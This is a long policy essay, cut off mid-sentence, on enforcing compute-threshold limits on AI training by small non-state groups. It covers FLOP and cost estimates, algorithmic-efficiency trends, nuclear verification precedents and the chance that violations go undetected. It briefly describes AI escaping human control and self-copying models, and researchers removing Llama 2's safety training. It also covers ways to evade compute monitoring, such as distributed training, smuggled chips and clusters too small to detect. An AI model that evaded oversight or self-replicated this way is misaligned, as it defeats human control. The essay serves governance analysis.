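# Policing compute-intensive AI development by non-state actors, and why enforcement from outside is so difficult

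## What would be policed, and who would do the policing?

Compute, or computing power, is the processing capacity used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Specialised chips supply most of it. Because the most capable models have needed enormous amounts, many proposals for restricting dangerous AI development would have a law or treaty set a training compute threshold, an amount above which a duty or ban applies, and have someone enforce it. These proposals are mostly written with a few very large companies in mind, but the rules would bind every non-state actor, meaning any developer that is not a government, from the biggest technology corporations to private or criminal groups of a few dozen people. Some of these developers are in, or could move to, countries whose governments are unwilling or unable to enforce the limit.

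The motive for this policing is fear of harm too large for courts to remedy afterwards. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, sort the risks into accidents, deliberate misuse, and structural risks, which arise when a technology changes everyone's incentives. They cite a small drug company in North Carolina whose researchers used AI to search for toxic molecules and had 40,000 candidates within hours, many of them predicted to be far deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, fear a larger harm, that an AI much smarter than humans will escape control and kill everyone. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants such development halted, and they report that many experts put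 the chance of extinction at around 10%. They also acknowledge that experts disagree. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, so a majority gave less. The more than 100 experts who advised on the second International AI Safety Report found that some risks were already causing harm and others were uncertain but potentially severe, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. How much policing is justified depends a good deal on whose estimate of the risks one accepts.

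### One training run in numbers

A modern AI model consists of billions of parameters, numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, chips repeatedly adjust these numbers until the model predicts its training data well. Running the finished model is called inference. Training runs are usually measured by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) they use, each a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives 2 × 10²¹ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-2 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, ten thousand times as much.

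Trinity Large is a useful specimen because no giant made it. The San Francisco start-up Arcee AI trained it with two partner firms, one of which ran the chips and the other of which prepared the data. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, describe a model with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for any one token (a token is a word or a piece of one), trained on 17 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per active parameter per token, which gives

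$$6 \times (13 \times 10^{9}) \times (17 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP},$$

or about a fifteenth of GPT-4's total. The work ran on a cluster, a set of chips connected so that they can work on one task, of 2,048 Nvidia B300s. To compare clusters built from different chips, people convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same performance. VentureBeat credits the B300 with twice the speed of the H100's generation, so Arcee had something like 4,000 H100-equivalents. Arcee AI had paid for just over 30 days on them. The company had 30 employees and had raised just under $50 million, and The Decoder puts the bill at roughly $20 million. (That is about $12 per chip per hour, so the sum may well include more than chip time.)

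Running the finished model takes far less hardware than training it. At two bytes per parameter, Trinity Large fills about 800 gigabytes, which ten H100s can hold in memory. Arcee also published the parameters, making Trinity an open-weight model that anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and change. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, cite researchers who stripped the safety training out of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 Chat with only $200 and one chip. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

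Most proposals target training for a practical reason. Until a model is published, an enforcer has to find thousands of chips working together for a month, but after that, running the model takes only about ten chips, which could be anywhere and in any number of places at once.

### Why the limits fall on chips

Sastry and colleagues base their case for governing compute on four properties. First, large amounts are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling, and a data centre on that scale needs permits and a large grid connection. Second, compute is excludable, because anyone who wants to use a chip must own or rent it, and whoever holds the chip can cut off a renter. Third, it is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, then multiply the two to find the most training a cluster can do in a given time. Finally, the supply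 chain is concentrated. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC held about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, and Nvidia has over 90% of the market for AI data centre processors.

Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, so a rule that covers only those chips can leave phones, laptops and ordinary servers alone.

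The other ingredients of AI lack these properties. Once someone posts an algorithm or a dataset, anybody can easily copy it, and taking down the original doesn't remove the copies. The US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that software resembles speech, so regulating it could raise First Amendment problems in the United States and similar problems elsewhere. Skilled people are also hard to regulate, because their skill is hard to measure and they have civil liberties. Scher and colleagues would nevertheless police research as well as chips, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute each year, which would gradually make a limit on chips alone ineffective. They admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea".

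Controlling compute has weaknesses even where it should work best. A satellite image of a data centre does not reveal what its chips are doing, and most large data centres do ordinary work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) criticises existing policy instruments for assuming technical feasibility without demonstrating it. *Beyond Training* (2026) takes up another problem, which is that a developer can use compute at inference instead of in training, for instance by having a model reason at length or attempt a problem many times. A model trained below a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP can then perform like one trained above it.

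Small groups are hard to detect at all, because only large quantities of compute are conspicuous. On the power figures that Sastry and colleagues use, 300 H100s draw about 0.4 megawatts and fit into 38 servers, which is too small an installation for a satellite to detect. The concentrated supply chain still helps with enforcement, mainly at the point of sale, because even a small buyer has to get the chips from somewhere.

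### Who the drafters had in mind

Non-state developers fall roughly into three kinds, and an enforcer has different leverage over each. Large companies have known addresses, auditors and shareholders, and they need a steady supply of new chips. Belfield would use that need by allowing only compliant companies to accumulate the hardware for the largest runs. Small lawful groups include start-ups such as Arcee, university laboratories and volunteer projects that build models in the open. They will mostly obey a rule they know about, but a licensing procedure whose cost a large company would barely notice could force them to stop. The third kind hides from the law and includes criminals, terrorists and people who think the ban is wrong and carry on. Sastry and colleagues note that non-state groups commonly try to get around controls on explosives, chemicals and biological agents.

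Proponents of compute rules say openly that the rules are meant for large companies. Belfield expects regulation to concern 5 to 10 of the world's biggest firms, since no academic group, open-source group or start-up could afford the largest training runs. Sastry and colleagues reach the same conclusion about a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure in a now-lapsed 2023 US executive order, because the cloud bill alone would be at least $100 million. They want small-scale compute left out of the rules to protect privacy and avoid concentrating power, and they accept that this leaves a gap. AlphaFold 2, a specialised model that predicts the shapes of proteins, needed less than 10²³ FLOP, and compute controls could not reliably catch a dangerous model of that size.

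All of this holds at 10²⁶ FLOP, but not at the lower limits proposed by the people most worried about extinction. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10²² upwards. Trinity Large would have been illegal. The two smaller Trinity models, which Arcee trained on 512 chips, come to about 6 × 10²² and 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP by the same rule of thumb, so an international authority would have had to approve and monitor both. A strict threshold therefore covers more activity and changes who is policed, from a handful of corporations to a population that includes a 30-person start-up. Some of these developers will presumably continue in secret rather than stop.

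### Three layers of enforcement

In domestic policing, a state uses regulators, police and courts against developers on its own territory. In verification between states, governments check that other governments are policing developers at home and are not running secret projects of their own. Outside enforcement is an attempt by other states or international bodies to stop development on territory they do not govern, after the local state has failed to stop it. The local state may be unable to act because it lacks the means, or able but unwilling.

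The first article of the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted contains all three. Each party "prohibits and prevents" the development of superintelligence within its borders, submits to verification, and "assists, or does not impede" reasonable measures against such development in states that have not signed. Belfield divides the same work among separate institutions. National regulators would supervise companies, an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would monitor the regulators, and a chip agreement would deny advanced chips to countries without a certified regime. Aguirre (2023) proposes a similar structure in *Keep the Future Human*, with duties on chip makers at home, an international agency, and export controls against countries that stay out. The precedent for international monitoring is weak for great powers, where monitoring matters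 most. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that IAEA-style monitoring applies largely to regional powers, and that great powers have never submitted to anything as invasive.

A group of twenty people with 300 H100s in a rented industrial unit would have spent about $9 million on the chips, at the price Scher and colleagues quote of about $500,000 for sixteen. If the chips ran at 30% of their rated speed, a typical assumption, the group would pass 10²² FLOP in a little over a day and 10²⁴ in about 130 days. Reaching 10²⁶ would take 36 years, so a rule with that threshold would never apply to the group. The draft treaty bans clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, so the group would violate it on connecting the seventeenth chip. If the group then trained beyond the treaty's limits without permission, its purpose would make no difference, because such training is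 presumed under the treaty to aim at superintelligence.

Suppose the strict rule applies and the twenty people live in a country that enforces it. The police might get a lead from the chip seller, if a know-your-customer rule obliges sellers to identify buyers and report suspicious ones. A lead might also come from the electricity supplier or from a member of the group who has second thoughts. The run could finish before the police find the unit. Once they find it, though, it is routine for a judge to sign a warrant and an officer to switch off the machines.

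Inspectors from another treaty state would deal with the group only through the host government. They might notice, for example, that 300 chips in the import records are missing from the national register. They cannot raid the site themselves, but they can tell the host government, which sends its own police, or accuse it of deliberately ignoring the group. Verification adds information and pressure to domestic policing, but a local force still has to act on them.

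If the group is instead in a country that never signed, or in a district that the government does not control, nobody will serve a warrant. Foreign governments can block further chip sales, but the group already has the chips it needs for a run of about four months. They can also sanction the host state, but that helps only if the state is able to find and stop the group. Scher and colleagues start with diplomacy and sanctions but leave room for other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. Before any sabotage or attack, somebody would have to find the one industrial unit where the group is working.

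Outsiders can enforce rules more easily if the group rents its chips over the internet from a cloud company in a cooperating country. That country can order the company to close the account, wherever the twenty people are. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats cloud companies as regulatory intermediaries, able to keep records, verify and enforce. A group that expects to be policed would therefore have good reason to buy its chips instead.

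## How many groups could train a dangerous model?

The twenty people with 300 H100s would need 36 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. They could match a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today much sooner, because algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of compute yields, keeps rising. But the largest developers use more compute every year, so the newest capabilities keep getting harder for small groups to reach.

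### How fast the compute requirement falls

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, an early study, OpenAI researchers Hernandez and Brown (2020) calculated how much compute developers needed in later years to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019, developers needed 44 times less, a halving about every 16 months. Hardware improving at the pace of Moore's law would have added a factor of 11 over the same period. The two gains multiply, so a fixed budget would have gone nearly 500 times as far.

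Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, collected the estimates for language models in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). The most widely quoted estimate comes from a 2024 study in which he and several colleagues found that the compute needed for a given capability fell about threefold each year between 2012 and 2023. They counted only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text.

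His next attempt gave a higher number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first had to deal with the fact that models outgrow each test within years or even months, so that models from different periods have often not taken the same tests. They assumed that the score of a model *m* on a benchmark *b* follows

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big),$$

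where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The team fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. With all the models on one scale, they could compare how much compute it took to reach the same point in different years. Their main answer was 6 times less each year, and two other methods gave 10 and 20.

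The figure of 60 comes from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025). Scher sorted models from 2023 to 2025 by their average score on ten benchmarks. For each score level, he drew a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The slope of each line gives the yearly rate at which the compute needed for that score fell. The median rate is 16 times a year, and a weighted average is 57, rounded to 60 in the title.

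That average depends heavily on a single line, which covers less than seven months of 2025 and falls at a rate of 30,000 times a year. Without that line, the same weights give an average of about 25. In the comments under the full text of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic suspected that two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were distorting the result. The critic argued that their makers had used extra compute to make up for poor algorithms, so almost any successor would look like a huge saving. Scher reran the analysis without them and got an average of 44 and the same median, 16, and the critic withdrew the claim. The critic still thought the method overstated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks. But the critic's forecast for the following year on the same measure implied a fall of about 13 times, which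 is not very far from Scher's estimate. Scher's overall guess is 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Scher measures catch-up, which is how quickly a follower can repeat what somebody else has already done. A follower can use synthetic data, which is training material written by another model, or distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. In an example from Epoch AI's survey, DistilBERT kept 97% of a larger model's capability with 3% of the training compute. Such measurements leave out the compute that went into the larger model. Catch-up matters more for policing, because an enforcer wants to know when a small group can repeat an old result by any means. That is a reason to take the higher estimates seriously, even though they come from an institute that wants AI development halted.

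Catch-up might also slow down under a ban that worked, because if the large companies stopped, there would be no new and more capable models to distil. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a finding from a team at the University of Chicago that the largest algorithmic advances have historically needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A ban on the largest runs should therefore slow the efficiency trend as well, though nobody has measured by how much. Groups could still distil existing models, but the results would be only roughly as capable as those models.

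Other estimates are much lower. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2026), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the main innovations one at a time. At small compute scales, these accounted for a total gain of less than a factor of 100 from 2012 to 2023, or about 1.5 times a year, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000. Much of the remainder seems to appear only when developers train with a great deal of compute. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a separate analysis by Gundlach, puts progress at about 1.6 times a year if the amount of data and the size of the model stay fixed. These results are good news for an enforcer, since they suggest that the groups with the least hardware benefit least. The evidence is thin, though. Ho points out that the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, while the conclusions extend five orders of magnitude further, to 10²³.

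Ho's own best guess is now that models become 10 times more efficient each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though he says this guess could easily change. He is cautious partly because that rate would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier and is not very different in design. He suspects that better data explains a good part of the gain.

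### From 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP

Take a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, it reaches 10²⁴ FLOP after

$$t = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln r}$$

years. That is 4.2 years at 3 times a year, 2.6 years at 6 times and 1.1 years at 60 times. At Gundlach's 1.6 it is almost ten years.

If an H100 is rated at 10¹⁵ operations per second and training achieves 30% of that speed, one chip-hour delivers about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the 10²⁶ FLOP run costs $185 million (93 million chip-hours) and the 10²⁴ FLOP run costs $1.9 million (930,000 chip-hours). To finish in 90 days, the first needs about 43,000 chips and the second about 430.

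Hardware also improves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that it delivers 1.3 times more computation per dollar each year, and the third column below takes this into account. The last column shows how long it would be until 16 H100s, the draft treaty's limit for an unmonitored cluster, could complete the whole training run in a year. Sixteen H100s deliver about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP in that time. Because the treaty counts in H100-equivalents, faster chips would not increase the computation allowed.

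| Yearly fall in required compute | Years from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Rental bill at that point | Years until 16 H100s suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | $0.6 million | 5.9 |
| 6 times | 2.6 | $0.9 million | 3.6 |
| 10 times | 2.0 | $1.1 million | 2.8 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | $1.4 million | 1.6 |

These figures are too low for a real project. The same calculation puts Arcee's Trinity Large at $2.4 million, about an eighth of its reported cost. Data, staff, failed experiments and idle chips presumably account for much of the difference. A more realistic price for 10²⁴ FLOP is therefore something like $15 million, not $1.9 million. A start-up, a rich individual or a successful criminal group could still raise that much. Perhaps ten companies could have paid for the original run, but many thousands of organisations have $15 million, and the main constraint would be finding people who know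 how to train a model.

None of these groups would be at the frontier, because the frontier would have moved in the meantime. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, against $433 million in all of 2023. Its compute spending is growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. Some of that money goes into serving customers, but suppose that the compute used in the largest training runs also triples each year. If algorithms become 6 times more efficient each year, a group with a budget of 10²⁴ FLOP matches today's 10²⁶ model after 2.6 years. By then the largest developer trains with 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP and has the same improved algorithms, so the small group's compute disadvantage has grown from 100-fold to 1,700-fold. Ho concludes in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that better algorithms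 contributed less to progress than more compute did over the decade to 2023.

Small groups' lag behind the frontier may protect against some harms but not others. In cyber defence, a bank with this year's model may well be safe from a criminal with one from three years ago. But a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon stays dangerous however good the newest models become. Ho describes how frontier models could first become good enough to help novices, who shortly afterwards would have enough compute to train such models themselves. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are pessimistic about the proposal to invest heavily in defensive technologies and let AI spread, because some technologies, including biological weapons, look much easier to use for attack than to defend against.

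### What governments could lose for good

Efficiency is only one of the things that could put AI development beyond a government's control. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists fifteen and rates how easily governments could reverse each one. Barnett works at the same institute as Scher, and the regime he envisions closely follows the draft treaty. He defines a catastrophically dangerous model broadly, as one that could do catastrophic harm itself, substantially help build another that would, or do either after being modified.

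The first group of dangers concerns hardware. Chips might spread so widely that governments cannot find them, or more countries might start making them. Smuggled chips are especially hard to trace. Barnett rates both dangers as difficult to reverse, but he also writes that widespread proliferation "might be effectively irreversible", whereas a government with enough political will could recover chips from a limited number of hidden sites. He considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold, because only a few factories make them.

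Other developments make a training threshold less effective. Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, which seems right, since nobody can make researchers forget a better method. This progress also makes the hardware problem worse, because with a sixfold efficiency gain each year, 300 untracked chips can do next year what takes 1,800 today. He gives the same rating to new approaches that need far less training compute, including those that shift the work to inference. Distributed training, in which separate clusters work on one model, could let developers split a large run across clusters that each fall below the limit.

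Barnett also rates three events as almost impossible to reverse: training a dangerous model, releasing one, and releasing a model that can acquire computers and copy itself without human help. The dangers he considers reversible are mostly political, such as lobbying by AI companies, states that refuse inspections, and a lack of credible deterrence.

This list could also support the view that compute limits are futile. Training efficiency has been rising for more than a decade, and Barnett himself says that compute-based control would become infeasible if this continued long enough, for instance until one consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model. Like Scher and colleagues, he would also restrict research, which he thinks governments would probably have to do for a pause of more than a few months. It may help that few people can meaningfully advance the frontier now, but rules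 for human researchers will achieve much less if AI systems learn to do the research themselves.

### After a model gets out

According to Barnett, a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but the best open-weight models are about one terabyte, which fits on thirteen H100s. A group could therefore run one of these models on a cluster that is legal under the draft treaty. In the worked example, 43,000 chips train one model in 90 days. The same chips could hold about 3,300 copies of it, at thirteen chips per copy.

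Barnett says governments would have to monitor inference to contain a dangerous model after its release, either by detecting forbidden uses or by making sure that chips run only approved models. They would have to do this even for clusters of a dozen or so chips. He thinks this could be prohibitively difficult. However, some dangerous uses may need so much inference, for example for very long reasoning or many copies working together, that they would still require a large cluster, which a government may already be watching.

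A developer can create this problem without publishing anything. Training puts copies of a model on many chips and saves intermediate versions, so a government that ordered a company to delete a dangerous model could not prove to other governments that every copy was gone. Thieves might also have taken a copy before anyone started looking. The police may be able to stop a model from spreading further if only a few people have it, but they are unlikely to succeed after thousands of downloads. If the model can do AI research, running it could also produce better algorithms, which would reduce the compute needed to train the next dangerous model.

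### The proliferation argument

In his Cambridge master's dissertation, *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) made a general case against relying on compute to govern AI. He argued that AI policy assumed a world of "Big Compute", where capable models need huge, visible data centres and only a few companies can build them. He expected five developments to undermine this assumption. Small models would need little compute, hidden models would escape registration, users would augment models after training, decentralised processes would remove the need for one large data centre, and open-weight releases would give everyone finished models.

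Kembery relied on a projection from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that the price of training a model to a fixed capability would fall about 1,000-fold in five years. That is a factor of about 4 each year, close to the product of Ho's 3 and the 1.3 for hardware. On this trend, matching the best models of 2024 would cost about as much as a family car by 2029. Kembery cautioned that progress might hit unknown ceilings, and that better frontier models might make small ones less attractive to build.

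Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports him most clearly on open-weight models. Epoch AI at first found that the best of them trailed the best closed models by three months on average, on an index that combines many benchmarks, but it puts the lag since January 2026 at four months. The lag is longer in hacking, which is closer to the harms that worry governments. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, and found it 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for earlier open-weight models. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, trails by 6 to 7 months, so it is not clear that the lag is still shrinking.

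The true gap may be wider than these figures. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot train for, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a measured gap of four months would be closer to eight. Some of the difference between public and private results may come from the testing itself, because people who run private benchmarks often use open-weight models through outside hosting companies, some of which may serve degraded versions. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was still significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

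Even a lag of eight months is short compared with the time needed to negotiate a treaty. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. If open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind, anyone will be able to download an equivalent by about November 2026.

There is less evidence so far for Kembery's claim that training itself will spread. Z.ai, which trained GLM-5.3, is a substantial company, and a small group that downloads the model could not have trained it. Chips are also still concentrated. Barnett reports that the vast majority, weighted by performance, are in relatively few large data centres, and the biggest sites have far more capacity than the rest. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in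 Tennessee.

A small group, however, needs a fixed number of chips, not a fixed share of the world's supply. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s as TPU chips for Google. A 10²⁴ FLOP training run in 90 days takes 430 H100s, about 1/4,700 of that shipment. Most of those chips go straight to very large customers, and a small group could not buy them. But if just 1% of a similar quantity ended up with untracked owners, 46 groups could train at that scale at the same time. Barnett notes that the number of chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly, even though most of the world's supply stays in American data centres. He wants governments to limit direct sales to small buyers and steer them towards renting chips in the cloud.

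### No known amount of compute

All these calculations start from a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP, but nobody knows whether a model trained with that much compute is dangerous. Developers find out what a model can do only after they have trained it. Benchmark scores are not a reliable measure of risk, and users can extend a model's abilities after training by giving it more time to reason. Barnett says that for these reasons there are no clear "points of no return", and that governments may recognise one only after they have passed it. He therefore argues for acting early. But acting early could restrict many harmless projects if the dangerous amount of compute turns out to be far above the legal limit.

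Barnett and Scher's research agenda lists the basic questions as open, including how the compute requirements of frontier models are changing and which compute a government would have to monitor during a halt. Proposed thresholds range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP. If a dangerous model takes 10²⁸ FLOP today, a group limited to 10²⁴ could train one in 8.4 years if the gap shrinks by a factor of 3 each year, or in 2.2 years if it shrinks by a factor of 60. If it takes only 10²⁴, a company the size of Arcee can already afford to train one.

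## What changes when there are thousands of small groups instead of two dozen states?

Governments have more than fifty years of experience checking whether other governments are secretly building nuclear weapons. Plans for an AI treaty often draw on that experience, so they assume a limited number of states that watch each other. Two dozen is an illustrative but plausible figure for the number of states that would matter most. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, Oxford researchers found public cloud data centres with AI chips in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suited to training. The count depends on the method, and a 2023 pilot study in OECD's *The geography of AI compute* found public cloud computing fit for training in only 13 of the OECD's member countries. Neither study covers the chips that companies and armed forces keep for their own use.

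### How states check on one another

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, examined which nuclear verification methods would carry over to AI. The most important nuclear treaty is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. All but ten of the world's states have promised, in the NPT or a regional treaty, not to acquire nuclear weapons.

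To check that promise, the IAEA first has each state declare how much nuclear material it has and where. Even a false declaration is useful, because inspectors can check the details a lying government has to invent. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration.

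Inspectors then compare the accounts with the material. They count and weigh containers, take samples, and install seals and cameras. They visit monthly, quarterly or yearly, depending on how fast the state could turn the material into a weapon. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for a 90 to 95% chance of detecting a diversion.

None of this finds a site that the state has kept off the list. To find such sites, the IAEA depends mainly on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies, which have spies and better satellites and can monitor trade in suspicious equipment. If the IAEA has the legal power, it can follow up a tip by sending inspectors to swab surfaces for uranium particles.

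The IAEA reports serious cases to the United Nations, and other states decide what to do about them. The NPT itself sets no penalties. In the account of Emery-Xu and colleagues, it worked because the great powers made it a pillar of their foreign policy, offering protection to states that complied and threatening those that did not. They add that monitoring helps only if it leaves enough time to act. In symbols,

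$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{respond}} < t_{\text{breakout}},$$

where the last term is the time a violator needs to finish.

### The nuclear record

No state is publicly known to have acquired nuclear weapons while party to the NPT. Seven tried: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. North Korea succeeded, but only after leaving the treaty. Baker also found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of material from a plant under IAEA safeguards.

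The states that cheated did so outside the facilities that inspectors visited. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities while under the IAEA's standard safeguards, and the IAEA did not notice. It also missed weapons research in Yugoslavia and suspicious foreign purchases by South Korea. Iraq came close to building a bomb, and part of its secret programme was in buildings next to the ones that inspectors visited. Outsiders learned of the programme only after a US-led coalition had defeated Iraq in 1991.

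The negotiators had designed these safeguards for declared sites. Experts Baker cites think the negotiators expected intelligence agencies to spot any secret plant, doubted that most states could build a whole fuel cycle alone, and believed that no government would let inspectors go wherever they liked. After Iraq, the IAEA wrote a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to almost any location in a country. More than half of the states without nuclear weapons have adopted it.

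Baker knows of no major failure under the stronger rules, but he calls them nearly untested. Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapon while subject to them. The IAEA found traces of undeclared activity there, though Iran kept it from learning the details. In 2021 the IAEA was still checking 60 of the 132 states under the stronger rules for undeclared material or activities. The lack of known failures doesn't prove much, because few states are known to have tried to cheat and a perfectly kept secret would not appear in the record.

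The IAEA has investigated real undeclared facilities in four countries, and how it found them matters more when the targets are small groups. In Iran, North Korea and Syria it acted mainly on intelligence tips, and in Iraq it had special powers because Iraq had lost a war. The tip about Syria's main site came after Israel had bombed it. Intelligence agencies could supply these tips because they had few governments to suspect and good reason to watch each of them for years.

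They also had time to catch violations. The United States accused Russia of breaking a 1987 treaty about five years after Russia began work on a missile the treaty banned. Five years after the accusation, by American officials' count, Russia had still deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles. Baker tentatively judges the monitoring adequate, because Russia had not gained much by then. The twenty people with 300 H100s need 130 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so even a yearly inspection could miss the entire run.

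Baker is cautiously optimistic about verifying limits on AI training, but only training that takes thousands of specialised chips. He thinks states could verify these limits about as well as they verified nuclear ones if engineers develop secure ways to inspect chips without exposing their users' secrets, and if governments set up a modest verification system early and expand it later. He did most of this work as a contractor for OpenAI's policy researchers, who presumably had large developers in mind.

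### The effect of numbers

Suppose each of *N* actors has a probability *p* of committing a violation in a given year without anyone noticing in time. The probability of at least one such violation is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^N.$$

If *p*, each actor's chance of a violation in a given year, is 0.1%, the chance of at least one violation that year is 2.4% with 24 actors and 91% with 2,400. The average wait for a first violation falls from about 42 years to five months. To get the yearly risk from 2,400 actors back down to 2.4%, an enforcer would have to reduce each actor's chance to 0.001%.

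The 0.1% is an assumption, but a plausible one given the record of the NPT. About 180 states have been bound by the treaty for up to 50 years, or at most 9,000 state-years. The seven weapons programmes in that time give a rate of roughly 0.08% per state per year, and the four that built secret facilities despite IAEA monitoring give 0.04%. Most of these states had no nuclear industry to misuse, so the rate among the capable ones was higher. Nobody has comparable figures for private AI developers.

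The formula also assumes that the actors are equally able and that their violations are independent. Equal ability turns out to matter little. If the probabilities differ and each is small, then

$$P \approx 1 - e^{-(p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_N)},$$

so only their sum counts. If just 120 of the 2,400 groups have the skill to train a dangerous model, and the others have no chance at all, the yearly risk is 11%. An enforcer who knew which 120 they were could concentrate on them, but skill is difficult to see from outside.

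Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Small groups read the same forums and buy from the same dealers, so a good trick for evading detection could reach all of them within days. If such a trick appears in one year out of 50 and gives every group a 5% chance of an undetected violation, and no violation goes undetected in other years, each group's average annual chance is still 0.1%. The chance of any undetected violation in a given year falls to 2%, close to the figure for two dozen states, but about 120 violations would go undetected in a year when the trick appears.

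| Case | Chance of at least one violation a year | Average number a year |
|---|---|---|
| 24 actors, 0.1% each | 2.4% | 0.024 |
| 2,400 actors, 0.1% each | 91% | 2.4 |
| 2,400 actors, only 120 of them able | 11% | 0.12 |
| 2,400 actors, 0.01% each | 21% | 0.24 |
| 2,400 actors who share one trick | 2% | 2.4 |

A violation also need not be a disaster, since many groups that crossed a legal limit would produce a mediocre chatbot. The calculation gives only the chance that enforcement fails. The harm from a failure depends on what the model can do and what its owners want.

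### Nothing declared, nobody to retaliate against

A treaty binds states, so a private group has duties under it only through the state where it operates. The group declares no sites for inspectors to check, and the IAEA did worst with undeclared sites.

The IAEA can also report a state when it cannot confirm compliance, even without proof that the state has broken the rules. Baker sums up this principle as "guilty until verified innocent", though the IAEA applies it less strictly in practice. This advantage is hard to transfer to private people, because criminal courts require proof of guilt. Police who cannot tell what a group is doing with its computers have no case yet, and many of their leads will turn out to be false alarms.

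Enriching uranium scatters particles that a laboratory can identify long afterwards, but Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. Inspectors who gain entry may find only an empty room with good wiring if the group has already removed its chips and wiped its disks.

Smallness also makes sampling less efficient. In Baker's sketch of an AI treaty, every chip has a unique identifier and a registered location. Inspectors pick identifiers at random and ask the owner to show them the chips. To have a probability *q* of noticing that *m* chips are missing out of *N* on the register, they must check

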